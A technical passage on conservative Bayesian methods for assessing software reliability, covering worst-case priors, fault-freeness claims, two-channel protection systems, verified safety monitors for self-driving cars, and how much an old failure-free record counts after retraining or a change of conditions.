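With 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the worst-case probability of failure on a random demand is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100. The 1% doubt contributes a thousand times as much to this figure as the claimed pfd does. The Sizewell assessors would have needed 99.91% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to treat 10⁻³ as the true value on belief alone.

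Even a little testing changes this, because a system that always fails cannot pass a single test. The worst prior still has two points, with probability θ at ε and 1 − θ at some higher pfd, z. After n failure-free demands, the chance of failure on the next one is

[θε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ]

and the assessor looks for the z that makes it largest. If z is high, the bad system would probably have failed already. If it is low, the bad system does little harm. The worst value is roughly ε + 1/n, a system that had a fair chance of getting through the test.

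With θ = 0.99, ε = 10⁻⁵ and a thousand failure-free demands, the worst z is about 0.00101. The good system contributes 9.80 × 10⁻⁶ to the numerator and the bad one contributes 3.68 × 10⁻⁶. The denominator is 0.984, so the result is 1.37 × 10⁻⁵.

| Failure-free demands | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 36 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 4.7 in 100,000 |
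| 1,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 in 100,000 |

After the first few tests, a good approximation is ε + (1 − θ)/(2.72θn), provided θ is high. Testing shrinks only the second term, so, as with confidence in a bound, the assessor can never claim anything better than ε without stating a further belief. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would find it hard to put a probability on an even smaller pfd, and might be more comfortable judging whether a simple system has no faults.

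The Sizewell reasoning therefore works once there are some test results. An assessor who is only 90% confident in 10⁻⁴ can treat 10⁻³ as a safe figure after 44 failure-free demands, provided the record is valid.

### Borrowing the wrong worst case

The two measures have different worst priors. For confidence in a bound, the bad system's probability of failure is just above p however long the test lasts. For the next demand, that probability starts at 1 and moves towards ε as the test continues. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses one measure's worst prior to calculate the other will think the answer is cautious when it is too optimistic.

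The same assessor, with 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵, wants to claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴. The worst prior for that claim puts the remaining 1% just above 10⁻⁴. Under this prior, the chance of failure on the next demand, before any testing, is 1.09 in 100,000. The true worst case for that chance is 1 in 100, about 900 times higher.

The opposite mistake is to use the worst prior for the next demand to calculate confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure on demand. After 12,000 failure-free demands, that prior gives its bad system a failure probability of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. Even the bad system then satisfies the claim, so the calculated confidence is 100%, whereas the correct worst case is 99.66%.

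An assessor might estimate the chance of surviving m future demands as (1 − h)ᵐ, where h is the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand. Bishop and colleagues call this shortcut incorrect because the worst-case prior for surviving m demands differs from the one for the next demand. Unlike some shortcuts, however, it errs on the safe side, because averaging (1 − x)ᵐ over the possible values x of the pfd never gives less than (1 − average pfd)ᵐ. After 1,000 failure-free demands in the same example, the shortcut gives an 87% chance of surviving another 10,000, while the true worst case is about 90%.

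### A solution for any number of stated beliefs

Most published CBI theorems each deal with one set of beliefs and one measure. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a more general problem for the chance of surviving the next m demands. The assessor can divide the possible pfds into any number of intervals and give a probability for each, and the test record can contain failures.

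The worst prior again puts each interval's probability at a single point. When the record is clean, these points crowd towards one critical pfd, y. An interval entirely below y has its probability at its upper end, an interval above has it at its lower end, and the interval containing y has it at y itself. After k successful demands, the worst-case chance of surviving the next m is

(1 − y)ᵐ (m + k)/k

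The ordinary Bayesian calculation with those points must also give the same chance. Only one value of y satisfies both conditions, and a computer can find it by repeated substitution. With two intervals and m = 1, this reproduces the result of Bishop and colleagues, and y is their z.

If the record contains failures, there is a second, lower critical pfd, and nearby points move away from it. This is why the good car in the earlier example moved from ε to the floor. An assessor then needs at least three intervals. With only two, the worst prior makes the good system perfect, the failure rules out the good system, and the worst-case chance of survival stays at zero.

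As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer from a complete prior. An assessor can therefore add beliefs one at a time and see how much each improves the result.

Salako and Muhammad compared their method with a uniform prior for a system that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. For CBI, they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

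| Failures in the record | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, the uniform prior requires about 90% fewer tests than CBI. All of that reduction comes from details of the prior's curve that CBI leaves out, and the assessor may have chosen that curve only for convenience. This comparison is unfavourable to CBI because a uniform prior gives only one chance in 10,000 that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. An assessor with good process evidence would start with much more confidence that the pfd is that low.

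The choice of intervals can also make a claim unattainable. If the upper boundary in this example were above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, no amount of successful testing after one failure would be enough to reach the 99% target. An assessor should check for this before testing starts.

When developers find and fix a fault, they can keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix made no difference. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that this is more conservative than discarding the old record and starting the count again, which developers may think is cautious.

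### How much of the answer comes from θ

CBI protects an assessor from beliefs nobody stated, but not from a stated belief that is wrong. In the 69-million-mile example, reaching 95% confidence takes log odds of 2.94, and the prior probability θ supplies 2.20 of that, about three-quarters. The driving only slightly more than doubles the odds. If the evidence justified θ = 0.7 instead, confidence after the same 69 million miles would be 83%. At θ = 0.5 it would be 68%, and at θ = 0.1 only 19%.

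The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is similarly sensitive to θ. After a thousand failure-free demands, it is 1.4 in 100,000 at θ = 0.99, 4.9 in 100,000 at θ = 0.9 and 29 in 100,000 at θ = 0.5. An assessor who can defend only a range for θ should use the lowest value in that range, because the worst case always improves as θ rises.

Counting past successes seems unlikely to justify θ = 0.9 for the car, because showing that even one earlier fleet had met the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion miles without a death, a hundred times Waymo's total. A looser goal would be easier to check. If the goal were half the human rate, each earlier fleet would need 550 million miles without a death, and the new car would need 137 million at θ = 0.9.

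The simple, conventionally verified safety subsystem discussed earlier is more likely to justify such a belief. Where safety depends on the trained network itself, an assessor may have no good reason to hold that belief with more than 50% confidence, and CBI then requires almost as much failure-free operation as RAND calculated.

### Conservative relative to what?

The theorem covers every prior that fits the belief, but its guarantee also depends on a statistical model that assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles or demands. A small doubt about independence can overturn a high-confidence claim, as the earlier calculations on correlated tests showed.

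Salako and Zhao recommend dealing with such doubts by choosing a more general model that includes the original as a special case, stating a probability that the original is correct, and repeating the worst-case search. Their model of clustered failures does this for the independence assumption. But it cannot represent a software update that adds a fault, or failures that become more common in certain seasons or places. A cautious assessor may have to generalize the model more than once, and the mathematics gives no rule for when to stop.

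Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate only as a first approximation for cars that receive regular updates. They suggest it might be defended on the grounds that the unchanging safety subsystem, rather than the learned driving software, largely determines how often the car has a fatal accident. This defence fails if the developers retrain the part that prevents accidents.

An assessor who finds the method too pessimistic can state the belief that excludes the worst prior, give the evidence for it and run the calculation again. Some people will object that nobody really believes a system must have one of exactly two failure rates, and Bishop and colleagues concede that a real expert would expect a very long clean record to show a pfd well below ε. But anyone who finds the worst prior absurd must have some further belief that excludes it, and if there is no evidence for that belief, the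 low confidence is correct.

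## Arguing that a component may have no dangerous fault

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) cannot support a failure rate better than the engineering goal (ε), however long the component runs without failure, unless the assessor states some belief about lower rates. One such belief is that the component has no dangerous fault. A component with only cosmetic bugs counts as fault-free here. Its hardware may still wear out, but engineers estimate that risk separately.

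### Why zero differs from a very small number

A component with any pfd above zero will eventually fail if it faces enough demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) show in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that a system needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ for a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 demands, and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in pfd takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate.

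A fault-free component survives any number of demands. An assessor who is 99% confident that a component is fault-free can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will survive, whether it faces 100 demands or 100 million.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to the aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. They argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would satisfy that requirement by itself. But if, in the other 10% of cases, the software caused a catastrophe on one flight in 100, the average risk would be one in 1,000 per flight, which nobody would accept. Modest testing can deal with this, because software that bad would have only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 flights safely.

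### The chance of surviving a finite future

Strigini and Povyakalo combine the two kinds of evidence without asking for a complete prior. The assessor states only P, the probability that the component is fault-free. In the worst case, the remaining probability all sits at a single pfd, q. After n failure-free demands, the chance of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

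and the assessor looks for the q that makes this smallest, which again lies between the extremes.

Suppose P, the probability that the component has no dangerous fault, is 0.9, and the component has passed 1,000 demands. The value of q, the probability of failure per demand if it has a fault, that gives the lowest chance of passing the next 1,000 is about 0.00072. A component with this q has a 48.7% chance of passing 1,000 demands and a 23.7% chance of passing 2,000. Including the possibility that there is no fault, the chance of passing 2,000 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237, or 0.9237, and the chance of passing 1,000 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487, or 0.9487. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance of at least 0.974 that the component will pass the next 1,000. The general solution by Salako and Muhammad gives the same answer.

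For the next 100,000 demands, the worst q falls to about 0.000047. A faulty component would then have a 95.4% chance of passing the first 1,000 demands, but less than a 1% chance of passing all 101,000. The probability that a component which has passed the first 1,000 also passes the next 100,000 is therefore 0.9009/0.9954, or 0.905.

The figures depend only on the ratio of future use to past use, so they are the same whether use is measured in hours or miles. The second column below uses the flat prior from the earlier calculation, which assigns zero probability to the component being fault-free.

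| Future use compared with the record | Flat prior | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.9996 |
| As long again | 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.974 | 0.997 |
| Ten times as long | 0.091 | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| A hundred times as long | 0.010 | 0.516 | 0.905 | 0.991 |

With the flat prior, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the future period gets longer. In the other columns it falls only to P. But when the future period is a hundred times as long as the record, the record adds only half a percentage point to a prior of 0.9, so a claim about a long future period depends almost entirely on the prior.

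Strigini and Povyakalo also warn against using a uniform distribution for the rest of the prior. After 1,000 failure-free demands, it puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at about one in 18,000, compared with one in 38 in the worst case. The uniform distribution looks pessimistic because it gives a faulty component an average pfd of one half, but it also means that nearly all faulty components would fail almost immediately, so even a short record without failures seems to rule them out.

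A single failure caused by a design fault invalidates the argument, because the probability that the component is fault-free drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, since engineers usually withdraw such a product until they understand the failure. A repaired version needs a new prior.

### Why testing cannot supply the prior

Zhao and colleagues (2015) found that, in the worst case, testing hardly raises a low P. Suppose an assessor gives fault-freeness a probability of 90%, a pfd above 10⁻³ a probability of 5%, and anything in between the other 5%. In the worst case, that last 5% falls on a pfd too small for any test to reveal. Unlimited successful testing then rules out only the pfds above 10⁻³, so confidence in fault-freeness rises to at most 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

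They suggest that a reasonable assessor would reject a prior with a lump of probability at one pfd above zero. If the assessor accepts a smooth beta distribution instead, 10,000 failure-free demands raise confidence to about 0.993. Most of that increase depends on the shape of that distribution, which the tests cannot check.

### What can justify the prior, and how proofs go wrong

The best candidates for fault-freeness are components simple enough to analyse completely, but even for these, proof takes a lot of work. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the operating system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof. The work took 25 to 30 person-years.

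An assessor who has no proof that a component is fault-free might estimate the probability from fault counts. Suppose developers of similar components typically leave two faults before the final checks, and the checks catch 95% of faults. On average, 0.1 faults remain. If faults occur and escape independently, the chance that none remains is e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The main weakness of this calculation, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out, is that nobody knows how many faults the earlier products really had. The 95% leaves out faults that nobody ever found, so it is probably too high.

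A proof can contain a mistake or start from a description that does not match the world. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, add that a proof may cover the algorithm but not the executable code or the sensors, and that the proof tools may contain errors.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer gave correct commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Proving that the warning computer met its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define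 fault-freeness by the dangerous event itself rather than by the detailed requirements.

An assessor can add these doubts together. If the assessor allows 3% for a wrong specification, 2% for faults in unproved parts and 1% for an unsound proof, P is at least 0.94, however the doubts are related. A better proof tool would then improve P by at most one percentage point.

Littlewood and Rushby think doubts between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a thoroughly verified component, but they admit that assessors have no experience of estimating them. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test whether confidence gained from following standards predicts failure-free operation. Until assessors have evidence that it does, a doubt of 10⁻⁴ is hard to defend.

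### Similar products and near-perfect components

A record of similar products can support P only if the assessor says enough about the development process. Zhao and colleagues (2018) give an example in which failure-free tests increase the assessor's doubt. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the products are fault-free, and states one belief about how often the process yields a faulty product that passes its tests. After ten products complete their tests without a failure, the doubt rises to 5.7%.

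This happens because the stated beliefs allow a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of products are fault-free and all the others are reliable enough to pass. Such a process always produces clean records, so each new clean record makes the process more plausible. As in the simpler model, the assessor has to state a second belief about the share of fault-free products, but must also set an upper limit on the share of faulty products that pass. Ten clean products reduce the doubt about as much as in the simpler model if that limit is just under 1%, but increase it slightly if the limit is 10%.

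Since no test can distinguish a fault-free component from one that almost never fails, an assessor can also treat them as the same. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) calls a component "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is too small to matter over its lifetime. A reactor protection channel that faces 100 demands, two a year for 50 years, would qualify with a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, because it would have a 99% chance of handling them all without failure.

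Testing can raise confidence in near-perfection much further than confidence in fault-freeness. In one example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence in fault-freeness and counts a pfd up to 10⁻⁶ as near-perfect. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case doubt about near-perfection is 2.5%, and after ten million it is about one in 760,000. The corresponding doubt about fault-freeness would never fall below 2.8%.

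The gain is smaller than it looks, because ten million failure-free demands would support a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁷ under the zero-failure rule anyway. A pfd that is near-perfect for the planned number of demands may also be too high for a larger number. A component with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. If the component will be used much more than planned, the assessor has to choose a smaller pfd and justify it again.

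### Why two ordinary channels do not multiply

Engineers often protect a plant with two channels, either of which can shut it down. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with software written by separate teams have shown that failures often are not independent.

The reason is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. On a hard demand, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the pair has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. That is a hundred times worse than the simple product, even though the teams never communicated and the channels fail independently on each hard demand. In general, the pair's pfd is

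pfd of A × pfd of B + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. Nobody can normally estimate it for a particular pair.

Diversity is still useful, and in this example it makes the system ten times more reliable than either channel alone. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that the Airbus fleets had flown for very long periods with apparently no critical failure of flight controls that used diverse software. But such a record accumulates only in service, so it could not have supported a claim before the first aircraft flew.

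### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different claim about each channel. Channel A is complex, so the assessor estimates its pfd, p_A. Channel B is simple enough that it may be fault-free, so the assessor estimates the probability, p_B, that it has a fault.

If B is fault-free, the system cannot fail, because B handles every demand. If B has a fault, they assume that it fails whenever A does. The system therefore fails only if A fails on this demand and B has a fault. A hard demand can make both channels fail, but it cannot put a fault into B, which either has one or does not before the demand arrives. Knowing that B has a fault does not change A's chance of failing on a random demand, so

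pfd of the system ≤ p_A × p_B

This gives a faulty B no credit for the demands it would have handled correctly, but the assessor no longer needs to know which demands the channels are more likely to fail on.

The multiplication is valid if the two probabilities are known, but an assessor only has beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the plant, the assessor should wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assume that the system always fails if a shared fault exists. The bound becomes

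C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates if there is no shared fault.

In their example, the shared doubt C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻². The product of P_A and P_B is also 10⁻⁵, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the bound at about 10⁻⁵. That is about 100 times the 10⁻⁷ required at Sizewell B, the plant that prompted the work. To meet that requirement, the assessors would have needed a shared doubt below 10⁻⁷ as well as strong evidence for each channel.

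Littlewood and Povyakalo found another way to handle linked beliefs, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the probability of a fault in B is below 10⁻⁴. However the doubts are linked, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that both claims hold, and therefore that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

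The chance of failure on the next demand could still be far higher than 10⁻⁸, because the other 15% could conceal a very bad system. In a similar example by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor has a 5% doubt about each of two strict claims, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 5%. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and that the probability of B not being near-perfect is at most 10%, the worst case drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Firm limits on how bad each channel could be therefore lower the worst case more than stricter claims held with the same doubt.

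### A learned driver with a verified monitor

This argument is attractive for a self-driving car with a simple safety monitor, because nobody has to claim that the learned driving software is fault-free. Since the software drives continuously, Littlewood and Rushby use a failure rate for it:

rate of undetected dangerous errors ≤ M + F × P_B

Here F is the driving software's rate of dangerous errors, P_B is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one, and M is the rate of errors caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. F excludes the errors counted in M.

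Suppose the driving software has covered 10 million miles without an error that would have killed someone. With a flat prior, its expected rate of such errors is 10⁻⁷ per mile, or 10 per 100 million miles. If the monitor has a 90% chance of being fault-free and shares nothing with the driving software, the car's expected rate is at most 1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate of 1.20. Without the monitor, the software would need about 83 million miles without such an error to match the human rate. The record must include dangerous errors that the monitor stopped, or the calculation will count the monitor's benefit twice.

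The result is very sensitive to the fraction of the driving software's errors that also defeat the monitor. The table shows the expected number of undetected fatal errors per 100 million miles for different values of this fraction.

| Errors that also defeat the monitor | Monitor 90% likely to be fault-free | Monitor 99% likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
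| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

If half of the errors defeat both parts, a better proof of the monitor makes almost no difference.

### Whether the monitor can see for itself

The share is likely to be high if the monitor relies on the same learned perception as the driving software. Giving the monitor its own simple perception creates a different problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They doubt that a conventional car monitor can do all three. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash. Monitors that use the car's full perception can intervene at the right time but are too complex to verify.

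Their example is a monitor that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the pulses return from close by, it may miss a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the view. If the threshold is much lower, it may brake for falling snow. Adding software to distinguish snow from obstacles would make the monitor harder to verify.

Jackson and colleagues propose that the driving software supply the evidence and the monitor only check it. To continue ahead, the software selects lidar readings that show a clear path. The sensor digitally signs each reading, so the software can choose among readings but cannot invent them. The monitor checks that the selected points are far enough away and close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. They built this for a model-scale obstacle-detection problem, tested it on a race car and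 formally verified the check.

This removes learned perception from the part that must be trusted, but leaves the sensors and brakes in it. The check covers only part of safe driving. A cyclist may be about to cross a path that is now clear, and predicting that takes more than measuring distances. An assessor should therefore claim fault-freeness only for the collisions that the check can prevent, and count the rest in M.

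### When the driving software changes

Retraining the driving software changes the errors that the monitor has to catch, so a monitor that is reliable but not fault-free may become much less reliable. Suppose it always misses one kind of error, which accounts for one in 1,000 of the old version's errors but one in ten of the new version's. Its pfd rises from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹, even though the monitor itself is unchanged.

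A fault-free monitor does not have this weakness. As Strigini and Povyakalo explain, it stays fault-free however often each demand arises, provided the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same. The assessor has to estimate F and M again but can keep P_B. This works only if the proof covered every movement the new software might propose. For example, a proof that assumed a top speed of 40 miles per hour does not cover a version that drives at 60.

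### When stopping is dangerous

The two-channel argument was designed for systems such as reactors, where either channel can bring the plant to a safe state. A car has no equally safe state. Stopping suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. Jackson and colleagues note that handing control to a human is also risky, because people who only supervise tend to stop paying attention.

Littlewood and Rushby give an example from aviation. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, treated the data as implausible and reset part of the electronics. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

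The assessor therefore has to add the risk from unnecessary interventions. Suppose one unnecessary stop in 10,000 causes a death. If the monitor stops the car unnecessarily once every 100,000 miles, it adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If it does so once every 1,000 miles, it adds 10, as many as the driving software was expected to cause without a monitor.

Unlike fatal errors, needless stops at these rates are common enough to measure. A fleet that drives 300,000 miles without a needless stop can support a claim, at 95% classical confidence, that they happen at most once per 100,000 miles on average. It takes much longer to estimate how often such a stop kills someone, and that depends on the road, so a monitor that makes a car safer in town may make it more dangerous on a motorway.

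## Reusing a record after retraining or a move to new conditions

Most of the calculations so far assume that the record comes from the same system and conditions that the claim covers. This is seldom true for long for a learned system, because developers retrain it on new data and operators take it to new cities. By the time a record is long enough to be useful, the system or its conditions have usually changed slightly.

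After a change, an assessor can discard the old record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, read the proven-in-use rules of IEC 61508 as requiring this, and think the rules are too strict. A small change can ruin reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it would also leave some systems without a usable record. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo's fleet needs about four months to drive the 69 million miles in the earlier example, so monthly updates would restart the count before it reached that total.

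The opposite choice is to keep counting the old record as if nothing had changed, which is justified only if the assessor is certain that the change did no harm. Between these extremes, the assessor can state a probability φ that the new version or place is no worse than the old one, and calculate how strongly the old record then supports the reliability claim.

### The three-point worst case

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, an earlier paper by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, presents a conservative method for software replaced by a version thought to be better. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues covers the case where both versions have a failure-free record. The assessor has prior confidence θ that the old version meets the engineering goal ε, and confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The assessor wants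 to claim that the new version's failure rate is at most p. The same mathematics applies to a car that moves from one city to another, with the two cities in place of the two versions.

Many priors fit these two beliefs. The one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim has three points:

| Possibility | Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
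| Both are good | ε | ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both are bad | just above p | just above p | 1 − θ |
| The change did harm | f, the lowest rate possible | just above p | 1 − φ |

In this worst case the two doubts never overlap, so both subtract from the probability that the new version is good. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.8, that probability is 0.7. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the probability is zero.

After n_A clean miles on the old version and n_B on the new one, Bayes' theorem gives

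confidence = G / (G + B + H)

where

G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

H = (1 − φ)(1 − f)^(n_A) (1 − p)^(n_B)

Failure-free miles on the old version reduce B, because a bad old version would probably have failed. They hardly affect H, because a nearly perfect old version would have produced the same record. Only miles on the new version can rule out that the change did harm.

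### What 69 million old miles are worth

Suppose the old car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which at θ = 0.9 supports 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver. If φ = 1, the two versions' records can be added, and the same claim can be made for the new version before it has driven any miles.

If φ = 0.99, the old miles reduce B from 0.1 to 0.047, while H stays at 0.01 and G is 0.883. Confidence in the new version is therefore 0.883/0.940, or 93.9%, and it takes about 19 million clean miles on the new version to reach 95%. If φ = 0.8, confidence after the same old record is only 74%. The new version then needs about 177 million miles, which Zhao and colleagues give as around 170 million. The formula also gives the requirement for other old records:

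| Clean miles on the old version | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | 79 million | 112 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | none | 19 million | 73 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | none | none | 18 million | 161 million |
| 10 billion | none | none | 111 million | 258 million |
| 100 billion | none | 867 million | 1.02 billion | 1.17 billion |

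An assessor who is 80% sure the new version is no worse than the old one needs 177 million miles for it, although the old version needed only 69 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design, θ = 0.9, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the assessor could defend θ = 0.9 for the new version directly, starting afresh would take 69 million miles, and relying on the old record through φ would save driving only if φ were above about 0.95.

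An assessor who can defend both beliefs should use both. Salako and colleagues also solved this case, and with φ = 0.99 and θ = 0.9 for each version, their formula reduces the 19 million miles to about 11 million.

### When a long clean record counts against the new version

In the last column of the table, a longer old record at first reduces the miles the new version needs, then increases them, for much the same reason as in the correlated tests described earlier. A car that just met the goal would have only about a one in three chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, so a very long clean record is evidence that the old version was nearly perfect. In the worst-case prior, the old version is nearly perfect only if the change did harm, so the long record also makes it more probable that the change did harm. Once the record is long enough, every 99 further miles on the old version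 add about one mile to what the new version needs.

Few people would believe that an excellent old version makes a poor new one more likely, and Salako and colleagues agree that experience would not usually support this. They point out, however, that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out, and they advise assessors who get this result to look for a belief they have evidence for but left out.

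Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found an assumption that removes the effect. Under this assumption, which they call unconditional improvement, the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. In their example, more failure-free operation of the old version then always raises confidence in the new one. As the old record grows without limit, the result approaches the single-version formula with φ in place of θ, so confidence in the new version before it has run approaches φ.

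Adding an independent safety monitor is a good reason for this belief, because the new system can fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, however good the old one was. Replacing a system with one built by better methods supports only the weaker belief. The better methods may produce the safer system in 95% of cases, but if the old system turned out unusually well, the new one is less likely to match it.

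Retraining a network is more like replacing it than adding a monitor to it. The retrained network may fail in situations that the old one handled, even if it handles others where the old one failed, so its failures need not be a subset of the old network's.

### A change of season

A change of season can change operating conditions even if the software and the streets stay the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will continue through spring and summer. They count driving scenarios instead of miles. The claim is that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 in the new season, and the goal is one in 10,000. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets the goal in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter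 because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, they report a worst-case confidence of 84.4% if the assessor ignores the winter record, and about 89.9% if the assessor includes 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 from the new season, and that the gain levels off as the winter record grows.

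The study's exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is plausible, but its confidence figures look too high. The study omits its proof, and it lists the same beliefs as the case Salako and colleagues solved in 2021. Their formula gives 83% confidence without the winter record and 85% with it, so 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones. The formula also has confidence peaking at 86% at about 2,200 winter scenarios, then falling to 76% at 10,000. The study's graphs stop at 1,000, so the levelling off they show may be the approach to a peak. Confidence would level off permanently only if the assessor held a stronger belief, such as unconditional improvement.

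### What could justify φ

When a system moves to new conditions, an assessor can compare the two places directly. The system's overall failure probability is how often each kind of demand arises multiplied by how often the system fails on it, summed over all kinds. If the system is unchanged and each kind of demand is equally hard in both places, the system is safer where hard demands make up a smaller share. For example, if the car fails ten times as often in adverse scenarios as in others, reducing their share from 14% to 9% lowers its overall failure probability by about 20%.

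The remaining doubt is whether the assessor has identified the hard kinds correctly. Summer might bring more cyclists, and a network trained mostly in winter might handle them badly. The shares of 9% and 14% suggest that summer is easier, but they do not determine φ, which measures how likely that judgement is to be wrong.

Retraining is harder to assess because it can change how often the system fails on every kind of demand. Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources of evidence: simulated driving before each release, regression suites (collections of tests that every new version must pass), and formal checks that training has kept the network within stated safety limits. They also suggest restricting the training process. For example, developers might retrain the part that predicts traffic but leave the emergency braking unchanged.

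How many miles the new version needs depends on how well these checks catch harmful updates. Suppose one update in ten makes the car more dangerous, and the checks catch nine in ten of those. Then 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, of the updates that pass are harmful, so φ is about 0.989. After 69 million clean miles on the old version, the new one needs about 21 million. If the checks catch only half of the harmful updates, φ is 0.947 and the new version needs about 75 million, more than if the assessor could start afresh with θ = 0.9.

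Simulation is probably limited more by what the simulator can reproduce than by how many miles it can run. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles. If an update added one fatal error per 50 million miles, that much driving would almost certainly reveal it, provided the simulator could reproduce the error. But a fault that depends on, for instance, how real sensors respond to wet tarmac may never appear in simulation. Regression suites contain situations that somebody has already thought of, and if developers also train on them, passing is weaker evidence of how the system will handle new ones.

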